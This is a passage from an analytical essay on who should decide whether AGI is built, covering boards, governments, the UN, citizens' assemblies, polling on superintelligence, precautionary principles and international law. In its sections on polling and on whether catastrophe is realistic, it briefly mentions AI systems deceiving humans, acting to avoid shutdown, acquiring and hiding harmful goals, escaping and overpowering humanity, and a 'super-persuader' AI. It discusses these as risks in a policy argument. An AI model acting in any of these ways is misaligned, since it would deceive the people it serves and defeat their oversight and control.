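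A board can stop its own company faster than any treaty could, but its decisions can be reversed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days, the company had agreed to bring him back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. A board also has no power over rival companies, so five boards deciding separately are in much the same position as the five developers in the example above.

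In September 2026, President Trump said that several technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Such a promise may improve safety, but it does not give anyone outside the companies a say in whether AGI is built.

### Governments where the laboratories are

Unlike a company's board, a national government can bind all the companies on its territory, inspect them, and prosecute people who disobey. The United States, home to most of the leading laboratories, also has elections, so its government has a better claim to speak for its citizens than a board has.

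But Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and even they may not get what they want. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and that 67% of American adults in the poll disapproved of his handling of AI. Voters choose a president on many issues at once, so electing him does not mean they have given permission to build AGI.

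A national law also applies only within the country's borders. If the American government banned AGI and China did not, the ban would stop some of the most capable developers, but the rest would still decide whether to build it.

### An agreement among leading states

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a deal among all the major world powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's people but most of its frontier developers. If both governments enforced a limit at home and could check on each other, they could stop nearly everyone now close to building AGI.

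This makes the two countries the smallest group that could plausibly stop the project, but a decision by them alone would leave out almost four-fifths of humanity. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, warns that they might build superintelligence themselves and use force to prevent anyone else from doing so, which could shut other countries out of technological progress for good. The post compares this with the treaty that limits nuclear weapons, but argues that a monopoly on superintelligence would be worse because it would limit "the means of invention itself".

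That warning applies much more to an agreement to build AGI than to an agreement to hold back. A government can stop its own companies from endangering foreigners without anyone's permission, but it would need some claim to speak for those foreigners before exposing them to the risk. So the United States and China could reasonably agree on a halt between themselves, but they would need a much wider group to approve ending it. This is not quite fair to people whom AGI might have saved during the halt, and how much waiting would harm them is a separate question.

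### The United Nations

The United Nations has 193 member states, so almost everyone, including the girl in Azerbaijan, has a government with a seat there. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The Assembly can express the opinion of most governments, but its resolutions are generally recommendations and could not stop a laboratory from building AGI.

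The Security Council can bind every member state and authorise sanctions or force. It has only 15 members at a time, and the five permanent ones each have a veto. No general ban on AGI exists today, so the Council would have to pass one, and either the United States or China could veto it. But if a treaty banned AGI until the Council approved it, any permanent member could use its veto to keep the ban in force indefinitely. The curse can therefore work in either direction within the same institution, depending on what happens when its members fail to agree.

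These vetoes would reflect national interests as well as honest mistakes about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg note that some past vetoes presumably served the interests of the countries that cast them. The 41% figure is therefore not a forecast of how often the Council would get the decision wrong, and the real rate could be much higher if one of the five stood to gain from a bad outcome.

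### A citizens' assembly or a referendum

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it and make a recommendation. A global assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. It would probably have nobody from Azerbaijan, but an adult there would have the same chance of selection as an adult in California.

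The sample could be small and still useful. If 60% of the world's people held a certain view, a random group of 100 would have a majority for it about 97% of the time. The members might then change their minds after hearing the evidence, which is the purpose of the exercise. The main weakness is that somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing papers. AI companies would also find it much easier to lobby 100 people than eight billion.

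In 2021, a Global Assembly on climate change brought together 100 people chosen by lottery, but governments were free to ignore its conclusions. An assembly on AGI would have the same problem unless states agreed in advance to follow its decision.

A global referendum would give every adult a direct vote, but no institution keeps a register of the world's voters. National governments would have to run the ballot, including those that do not allow fair elections. Children and future people could not vote. Like an assembly, a referendum would also need states to enforce the result. Its advantage is that a government that defied the result would find it much harder to claim public support.

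### What people say they want

The best-known poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building it. FLI released the poll in October 2025 alongside its Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a prohibition (Fortune, 2025). Bryson Gillette, the research firm that ran the poll, questioned 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel, and reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

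The adults surveyed read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and rated reasons for and against building it. They then said how its development should proceed, and 64% were against developing it under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this figure down into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

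FLI also says, misleadingly, that only 5% of Americans support the status quo of unregulated development. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), these are the people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette counts 16% as "bought in", because it includes people who would leave development to normal business processes. That is close to what companies do now, so 16% is a better measure of support for the status quo. Hardin's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) goes further, quoting FLI's president as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes people who had no clear opinion.

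The survey's description may also have influenced the answers. It mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, but respondents also read that many researchers think superhuman AI could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. Opposition to expert-level AI, which is closer to AGI, was slightly lower at 57%, with 17% never wanting anyone to develop it and 40% wanting a halt until developers could prove it safe and controllable.

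Polls that FLI did not pay for also find that Americans want more caution, though most are about AI in general. The closest in wording is Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), a survey of 1,509 adults that Verasight sponsored itself. It found that 67% favoured a temporary pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, while 16% were against it and 17% were not sure. The question attributed the proposal to "some experts" but included no reasons against it, which may have raised support.

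In an Associated Press-NORC poll published a year after FLI's, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times. Another 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. So more than a third did not object to the pace, compared with FLI's 5%. But the two polls asked different questions, and someone can be happy with today's chatbots and still oppose superintelligence.

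Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Almost a third were unsure or did not answer. When asked to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries.

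Gallup found even more support for safety rules in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Among adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred maximum speed. This is useful evidence because the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that answer. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so some people may have been worried only about their personal information.

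These polls support slowing down more clearly than they support stopping. According to the full title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". All the respondents live in the United States, so the results don't show what the rest of the world wants.

### How much support is "strong public buy-in"?

FLI's statement would prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe. It does not specify how much public support would be enough. FLI's poll gives some idea of what different thresholds would require.

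If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% of American adults who were waiting for confirmation might accept it. Together with the 16% who already support it, they would make up half of adults. If another 16%, whom Bryson Gillette describes as ambiguous, all accepted it too, support would reach 66%, just short of two-thirds. Reaching 75% would require some of the 30% who said "never" to change their minds.

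Requiring a simple majority to approve AGI could set a condition that can be met, while requiring a large supermajority might amount to a permanent ban. The choice of population matters just as much. Two-thirds of the world's people could approve even if most people in Africa, who would face the same danger, were against it. A more demanding rule could require a majority in every major region, but that would give each region a veto. A single region could then mistakenly block AGI that would be good for everyone, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

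A serious definition would also have to fix the question in advance and say who gets to ask it. Otherwise a company could keep commissioning polls until it got the answer it wanted. Even when done honestly, repeating the question raises the chance of approving a harmful project. If five independent judges are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them will approve a harmful project only 0.9% of the time. But if they consider it afresh ten times, the chance that they approve it at least once rises to 8%.

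People can also manufacture public support for AGI. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who remembers hearing people there say things like "We need to sell the public on AGI". Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn consider a more extreme case, a "super-persuader" AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They conclude that consent would then no longer be enough to make most deals acceptable. A vote on superintelligence would mean little if voters had already been talking to such an AI, so it would have to take place before these systems exist, or with strong protection against them.

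A comment on thezvi's post objects that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, ever had this kind of approval. That may be true, but nobody had good reason to think mobile phones might kill everyone.

Requiring scientific consensus as well as public support would stop more harmful systems than requiring only one of them, but it would also stop more good ones. Suppose each condition had a 10% chance of letting a harmful system through and a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a good one. If these chances were independent, both conditions would let a harmful system through only 1% of the time, but at least one would stop a good system 19% of the time. In practice the public would partly follow the scientists, so requiring public support would add less protection than these figures suggest.

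### Are people well enough informed?

Most people have not studied AI, and many of the answers in these polls are probably first reactions. In FLI's poll, the three most popular approaches included regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software, although governments treat the two very differently. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that The Pulse of NH describes, a third of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. The pollsters did not ask for a probability, so this result is hard to compare with the forecasters' estimates.

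Better-informed people do not seem to be less cautious. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. The test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether people already knew about the dangers. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that learning about AI makes people more careful. But respondents who worked in technology or called themselves experts were more open to rapid development.

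People can also think through a policy when someone explains the arguments. The University of Maryland showed Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities of 60% to 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, and 74% to 81% found the arguments for it convincing. Afterward, 74% supported a treaty with an international agency to enforce it. Superintelligence is a harder subject, but the result suggests that people can find an opposing argument convincing and still reach a clear view.

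Estimating the chance of disaster from AGI takes expertise, although the experts disagree widely. But knowing how to train a model gives nobody special authority over how much risk other people should bear, so an assembly could leave the estimate to scientists and decide for itself how much risk to accept. The public seems to want roughly this arrangement. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations and national regulators, with technology companies fourth.

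### Should autocracies have a vote?

Any worldwide body would include governments that their own people cannot remove. The girl in Azerbaijan would have a representative at the United Nations, but her family would have had little say in choosing that person. It seems odd to take the decision away from American companies on behalf of humanity and then give part of it to dictators.

Leaving autocracies out would not solve the problem, because their citizens face the same risk as everyone else and an excluded government would have little reason to obey the decision. China in particular has leading AI developers, so an agreement without it would restrain only some of those who might build AGI.

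An international agreement could accept any government's promise not to build AGI, but require evidence of what a country's people want before counting that country in favour of building it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons even though the Soviet government was a dictatorship. The agreement depended on whether that government would keep its promise, which the Americans could partly check. A dictator's promise not to build AGI would be useful in the same way. There is much less reason to respect his vote to build it, because he would be claiming to accept a mortal danger on behalf of people who never chose him.

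### Would a global veto freeze the world as it is?

According to thezvi, the policy writer Dean Ball objects that a worldwide ban would need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Such a body could itself become a danger. It might also protect today's rich and powerful from a technology that could have helped everyone else.

This is a serious worry, but a ban does not have to take that form. Simeon, whose reply thezvi reports, points out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. thezvi also rejects the idea that the only options are building superintelligence as soon as possible or creating an all-powerful world body. Still, a rule covering every large computing centre worldwide would need more intrusive inspection than most existing bans, and its supporters should explain who would oversee the inspectors.

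Building AGI could entrench power too. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe scenarios in which the first organisation to create superintelligence gains such a large advantage that it determines the whole future. No later vote could undo that. A global veto is easier to limit. For instance, it could expire after five years unless a majority of members renewed it, which would also prevent a single state from keeping the ban in place forever. However, developers would get a new chance every five years to persuade a majority to let them go ahead.

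## What a precautionary principle says

People will have to decide whether to build AGI before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Precautionary principles are rules for such decisions, and people often sum them up as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces their appeal partly to past failures to control hazards such as asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe harm.

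There are many precautionary principles, and some would allow AGI research that others would forbid.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson broke precautionary principles down into three parts, which Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the "tripod": how bad the possible harm must be, how strong the evidence must be that an activity could cause it, and what people should then do. Someone who wants to ban anything that could possibly cause irreversible harm is following a precautionary principle. So is someone who wants some scientific evidence of the harm first, and then asks only for a safer substitute if a feasible one exists.

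The best-known version comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Whether or not it legally binds states, this is a weak precautionary principle, because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not require any particular action.

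The United Nations' *World Charter for Nature* (1982) is stricter. The General Assembly adopted it by 111 votes to one, with 18 abstentions, according to United Nations records. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, describes it as apparently the first international recognition of a strong precautionary principle, and quotes its rule that activities "should not proceed" when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. In the full text, this rule applies only to activities that are "likely to pose a significant risk to nature", so it is less extreme than the quotation suggests. Without that limit, it would stop almost any new technology. The people who propose such activities must also show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage.

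About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement at a conference in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even a minor one, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under the statement, decisions should also be made through an open and democratic process that includes everyone who might be affected, which for AGI means all of humanity. Someone who accepts the statement therefore has a reason to support both claims in the case for extreme caution, that the decision belongs to humanity and that whoever makes it should be very careful.

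The last two rows of this table show what a weak and a strong principle for AGI might look like.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| World Charter for Nature | Significant risk to nature | The risk is likely, but its effects are not fully understood | Do not proceed |
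| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect remain partly unproven | Take precautions; proponents bear the burden of proof |
| Weak version for AGI | Existential catastrophe or mass death | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective safety rules |
| Strong version for AGI | Existential catastrophe | A credible way it could happen | Do not build AGI until developers show it is safe |

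A company could follow the weak version and still build AGI as fast as its safety rules allowed, but it would have to stop under the strong version.

The harm condition also needs to be defined carefully. The harms usually named for AGI are extinction and a permanent loss of control. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), would add a world in which AI systems outcompete people for resources and leave them with miserable lives. A rule that covered only extinction would not apply to that outcome.

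Placing the burden of proof on developers means that they must meet an agreed standard of evidence before going ahead, and critics do not have to prove danger to stop them. The standard need not be absolute certainty, since nobody could prove even a bridge safe to that degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which critics must first provide some evidence of serious harm, and developers must then supply information about their product. It also gives a practical reason for making developers do some of the work. If a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to look for problems. This matters a great deal for AI, because outsiders usually cannot study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

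### Three ways to use the principle

People use precautionary principles to govern how they deliberate, how they treat evidence and which option they choose. Steel thinks a good principle governs all three.

As a rule about deliberation, the principle rules out any way of making decisions that breaks down when the science is uncertain. Steel's example is a regulator choosing whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water. The rule does not favour any of these limits, but it forbids the regulator from delaying the choice until scientists agree. A government would break this rule if it refused to regulate AGI until somebody calculated the exact probability of extinction, which may never happen.

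As a rule about evidence, the precautionary principle affects which mistakes investigators try hardest to avoid. Scientists usually take most care not to announce an effect that isn't there, but a safety regulator may have more to fear from missing a real danger. Toxicologists often take the dose that seems acceptable for animals and divide it by 100 to get a safe limit for people. An AI evaluator could similarly assume that a model has a dangerous capability unless tests give good reason to think otherwise. Critics object that favouring evidence of danger will gradually distort people's beliefs. One answer is to keep the safety margin separate from the scientific finding, as toxicologists can do when they divide by 100 without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats.

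The third use is to choose between options, such as building AGI, restricting it or banning it. Most of the controversy is about this use.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that using the principle in all three ways can count the same danger more than once. Suppose a government will accept a 2% risk from a new AI system, and the evaluators estimate the risk at 0.8%. To be careful, they double their estimate to 1.6%, and the regulator halves the limit to 1%. The system would have passed with either adjustment alone, but it fails with both. Rejecting it might be right, but nobody decided that a 0.8% risk was too high. A government can avoid this problem by having the evaluators report their unadjusted estimate and then publicly adding a single safety margin.

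### How much evidence is enough?

A precautionary principle needs a minimum standard of evidence. If a bare possibility of disaster were enough, the principle would forbid everything, even crossing a street. But a principle that required proof would be useless. Tobacco companies benefited for years from doubts about whether smoking caused cancer, and proof of extinction would come too late.

Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, report wide agreement that people should ignore sufficiently improbable risks. Regulators call such a risk *de minimis*, after a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. One example is a food additive with a one-in-19-billion lifetime chance of causing cancer.

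Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, first asks whether a threat is a realistic possibility, meaning that there are good grounds for taking it seriously. A threat's size may lower the standard of evidence only after the threat has passed this test. Hopster sees no credible scientific basis for the fear that 5G phone networks will damage everyone's health, so that threat fails the test however terrible the outcome would be. But if opponents of a scheme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight can show that a catastrophe is a realistic possibility, even limited further evidence should be enough to delay the scheme.

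Carter and Peterson argue that it is hard to require less evidence for greater harms, because people disagree about which harms are great. The loss of a salmon species is a disaster to a conservation agency but may matter little to a construction company. In 2012, the discovery of a spider thought to be extinct delayed a $15 million road project in Texas for several weeks, and builders and environmentalists disagreed sharply about how much losing the spider would matter. This is less of a problem for human extinction, which would be terrible for developers and their critics alike. People are more likely to disagree about milder outcomes, such as a world in which machines make most decisions, which some would welcome.

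### Is an AGI catastrophe a realistic possibility?

Hopster suggests judging whether a threat is realistic by looking for a well-understood mechanism, independent lines of evidence, agreement among experts, a system likely to produce surprises, and historical precedents. He proposes these criteria for climate science, but they are useful for AGI too.

The proposed mechanism is only partly understood. Flawed reward signals and the Hugging Face break-in are evidence for its early steps, but nobody has seen an AI system hold on to resources while people tried to shut it down, let alone defeat them. Theory, laboratory work and real incidents all provide some evidence, but they are not fully independent because many of the same researchers work on all three. Experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction. AI has produced surprises. Machines have never taken control from people, and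 comparisons with humans displacing other animals are loose.

These gaps give sceptics a strong case. The story requires AGI to be possible with foreseeable methods, to acquire harmful goals, to hide them, to escape and then to overpower humanity. If each step had a 20% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 0.03%. A long story can seem convincing because each part is plausible, even if the whole is very unlikely. Sceptics can also argue that the incidents of 2026 were failures of computer security, which engineers know how to fix, and that expert estimates are just opinions expressed as numbers.

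This argument does not bring the risk below the usual thresholds. A 0.03% chance is about 300,000 times greater than one in a billion, which Carter and Peterson use as an example of a negligible lifetime risk. With eight billion people alive, it also means more than two million expected deaths. A stronger objection is that none of these numbers means anything, because anyone can invent probabilities for a frightening story. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of extinction, but the danger from AGI still has much better support than the danger from 5G, since researchers have observed some of the early steps.

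It is reasonable to count an AGI catastrophe as a realistic possibility. The evidence is much stronger for an AI system causing great damage outside its developers' control than for human extinction, so a precautionary principle that applies to risks of mass death has firmer support than one that applies only to risks of extinction.

### When the estimates themselves are doubtful

Carter and Peterson also ask what to do when people distrust the estimate. Suppose scientists put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. Multiplying the two gives one in 100 billion, so the substance seems safer the less the scientists know about it. That can't be right, because the real risk could be much higher.

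Hopster replies that the multiplication is correct if people have already settled on the worst realistic outcome, but that they should worry less about that outcome if the evidence for it is weak. Hopster and his opponents both have a point, because people should worry less when they doubt an argument that something is dangerous and more when they doubt an argument that it is safe.

For example, imagine a researcher who has an argument that the chance of an AGI catastrophe is only 0.001%. She is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the chance would be 2% if it were not. Her overall estimate should be:

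0.95 × 0.001% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.1%

This is about a hundred times her original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong. The same method can reduce alarming estimates. Someone who has an argument for a 50% chance of catastrophe, but is only 20% sure of it and sees no danger otherwise, should settle on 10%.

The right response also depends on why people are uncertain. Hopster suggests more research when the existing findings are preliminary, but a different response when the uncertainty comes from the nature of the system and research is unlikely to reduce it soon. AGI involves both kinds of uncertainty. More tests could show how often today's models deceive their users, but not how a much more capable system will behave or how carefully governments will control it, because neither has happened yet. More research is therefore a sensible precaution, but only part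 of what is needed.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Even with a minimum standard of evidence, a strong precautionary principle faces a serious objection. Sunstein argues that every option carries risks, so the principle forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between.

Sunstein gives the example of arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, keeping the American limit at 50 parts per billion might have caused more than 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Spending that much can also kill people, because poorer people tend to be less healthy, and Sunstein estimates that it could have caused up to 30 deaths. The stricter limit might even have led people to switch from the public supply to private wells with more arsenic. Someone determined to avoid every serious risk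 could not choose either limit.

A ban on AGI could do harm in the same ways. It might delay cures for diseases, drive research to countries with weaker safety rules and cost a lot to enforce. Sunstein thinks people overlook such harms because they focus on one danger at a time and feel losses more strongly than missed gains. If so, a vivid story about machines killing everyone may distract people from patients who would die without a new drug.

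Sunstein considers weak precaution so sensible that no reasonable person could object to it. This leads to what Steel calls the dilemma objection, which holds that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones contradict themselves. But weak versions are not trivial, because a rule against demanding conclusive proof of harm can make a practical difference. Sunstein himself says well-organised groups sometimes demand such proof before they will accept regulation.

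Steel rejects most attempts to save the strong versions. Requiring better evidence is not enough, because there may also be good evidence that the precaution would do harm. Nor can people ignore a precaution's side effects. A surgeon who gives antibiotics to prevent an infection still has to consider that widespread use breeds resistant bacteria. Some defenders argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But a government that bans something is also acting, so it would be responsible for the harm its ban causes.

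The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simpler reply that most precautionary principles cover only severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This works well against many of Sunstein's examples. It is less helpful with AGI, because both sides believe millions of lives are at stake.

### Steel's test of proportionality

Steel's solution is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency means that a principle may not recommend a precaution if applying the same principle to that precaution would rule it out. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less burdensome of the precautions that pass this test.

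To apply the test, people first decide which harm they want to avoid, then choose the lowest standard of evidence that lets them apply the principle consistently. Steel argues that climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's economic output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. He does not consider that loss a catastrophe, so a principle against catastrophes can support the tax without also forbidding it. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel never properly defines "catastrophe", so it is unclear how to compare an economic disaster with a medical one.

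AGI is a harder test because it might prevent catastrophes as well as cause them. Suppose a government adopts a principle that forbids any activity that could credibly kill a million people. The principle forbids building AGI. But AGI might also design a vaccine to stop a pandemic that could otherwise kill more than a million people. Banning AGI could then credibly kill a million people too, so the principle also forbids the ban, which is the contradiction Sunstein describes.

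The government could try to solve this by raising the harm condition from a million deaths to extinction. An ordinary pandemic would no longer count, and the principle could support a ban. But the contradiction would return, because somebody might engineer a pandemic to kill everyone, and AGI might be the best defence against it.

Raising the standard of evidence might help. Suppose building AGI adds a 1% chance of extinction, while banning it adds a 0.05% chance because people would be less able to stop an engineered pandemic. If any credible risk counts, both options fail. If the government ignores risks below 0.1%, only building AGI fails, so the government can consistently ban it. But if the two risks were equal, no standard of evidence could separate them, and Steel's test would not support a ban. The test supports a ban only when people can show that AGI is the greater danger, which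 requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities that they don't have.

If the government forbade AGI but allowed specialised AI that designs vaccines, it might avoid much of this difficulty. This narrower precaution would keep some of the protection against pandemics and sacrifice less than a ban on all advanced AI, so efficiency favours it. Somebody could also use specialised biology models to design a pathogen, so the same principle would require controls on who can use them. Under Steel's test, whether this compromise is good enough depends mainly on how much better AGI would be than the specialised models at stopping a pandemic, but the test gives no way to estimate that difference.

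### The case for putting innovation first

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the principle slows useful innovation in AI. They want governments to encourage new technology by default and deal with problems as they arise. This approach makes sense for a faulty product that a company can withdraw, but it is much less convincing for AGI, because people might not survive the first serious problem or might no longer be able to correct it.

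The law professor John McGinnis raised a more specific objection in *Accelerating AI* (2010), arguing that governments could not effectively enforce a ban on dangerous AI and would do better to speed up research into friendly AI. If he is right, a ban could leave the most reckless developers in the lead. But his proposal depends on researchers learning how to make AI safe before somebody builds a dangerous system, and funding safety research does not require speeding up AI in general.

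The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary one. It applies to all technology and starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under the principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction, taking account of the burdens it would impose and the benefits people would lose. Any restriction should also be proportionate to the danger.

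More's demand to weigh the downsides of caution is reasonable, and Steel's proportionality would require much the same. They differ mainly over what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the proactionary principle, developers may go ahead, while a strong precautionary principle would make them wait. More's default works well when people can learn from their mistakes, but when a mistake could be permanent, the case for waiting is much stronger, unless waiting is just as dangerous.

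### Sudden and accumulating risks

The right precaution also depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the danger of a sudden disaster that someone with centralised control could cause, as in a nuclear war. An accumulative risk builds up as many separate uses of AI weaken the systems people depend on, until a shock brings those systems down.

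Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank planning it. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but for a long time a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Everything seemed fine until reserves fell so low that one failure could spread. Something similar might happen if companies, armies and governments all came to rely on AI systems that could fail together.

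Stopping the development of more powerful AI could remove much of the decisive risk, but it would not solve this problem, because people could keep installing existing models in more places. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring the whole system and testing how well it withstands shocks, as central banks have done with commercial banks since the financial crisis. For instance, a government could check whether hospitals and power companies could keep working if a widely used AI model suddenly failed. Such a test would do little to stop a superintelligence trying to seize power, so a government worried about both dangers would need both kinds of precaution.

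Vredenburgh also shows that the same principle can give opposite answers depending on how many decisions people consider at once. Suppose it forbids any activity with more than a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, and developers plan ten new models that each carry an independent 0.1% risk. Each model passes by itself, but together they carry a risk of about 1%, twice the limit. She thinks the principle may even require people to release each model, since the benefits are large and the added risk is tiny. The principle doesn't determine whether to judge the models separately or together.

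Häggström's view that a limit should cover the whole enterprise suggests a solution. A government could subtract the risk of each new model from a single allowance. With a total limit of 0.5%, developers could release about five of these models before they had to stop or make the next ones safer. Somebody would still have to decide which models and years to include, and companies would compete for the remaining allowance. But these are ordinary political problems, and governments already face similar ones when they limit total pollution.

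Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take such a broad view, given how they have handled climate change. The alternative may be to wait for an accident that frightens people into supporting a ban. She points out that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means to save others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change people's minds without ending civilisation. With accumulative risks, there may be no useful warning, because the system can absorb small failures until it is close to collapse.

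## Whether international law already requires precaution

Governments may already have a legal duty to take precautions against AGI. The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has five steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so it binds states even without a treaty on the subject.
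2. It covers threats to human life from new technology as well as damage to the environment.
3. The possible threat from AI is serious enough to trigger it, although experts disagree about the probability.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, including threats that private companies create.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

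International courts have not clearly accepted that the precautionary principle binds states by itself, or that it applies outside environmental law. The right to life gives firmer support to the argument that international law already requires precaution in building AGI.

### Is precaution a binding rule?

International law comes mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom, which binds states generally. A practice becomes custom when most states follow it because they believe the law requires them to. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024, but Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address extinction. Their argument therefore depends on a rule that binds states without a treaty.

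The ruling that best supports an existing legal duty of precaution concerns deep-sea mining. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed that the growing number of treaties containing precaution had started a "trend" towards making it customary law. That falls short of saying it already was customary law. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel on biotech products had called the legal debate unsettled and noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law.

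In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held that states have customary duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate in protecting the environment. It described precaution only as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules, a lower status than Druzin and colleagues claim for it.

Even as a guide, precaution can make a state's duty stricter, provided the state already has that duty. A state with a duty to prevent harm must act with due diligence, which means doing everything it reasonably can, though it need not succeed. The court included precautionary measures, where necessary, in due diligence. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, praises the court's treatment of precaution and quotes a later passage under which states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay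 prevention.

### Does it apply outside environmental law?

The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that precaution in general international law covers only the environment. Druzin and colleagues disagree, citing *Artegodan*, in which an EU court held that precaution also protects health and consumer safety. They also cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and a WTO agreement that lets countries adopt provisional food safety measures when the evidence is insufficient.

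These examples show that states have often agreed to take precautions to protect health, but not that every state must do so for every technology. *Artegodan* interprets EU law, which does not bind the United States or China. The treaties deal with particular hazards, so accepting precaution for pesticides does not commit a state to accepting it for AI.

Druzin and colleagues also argue that environmental law was about people from the start. The Rio Declaration, for example, places human beings "at the centre" of its concerns. It would be odd if states had to be careful about a chemical that might poison a river but not about a machine that might kill whole populations, and this is a good reason to extend the law. But the Rio rule on precaution refers to environmental degradation, and a court cannot simply assume that states agreed to more.

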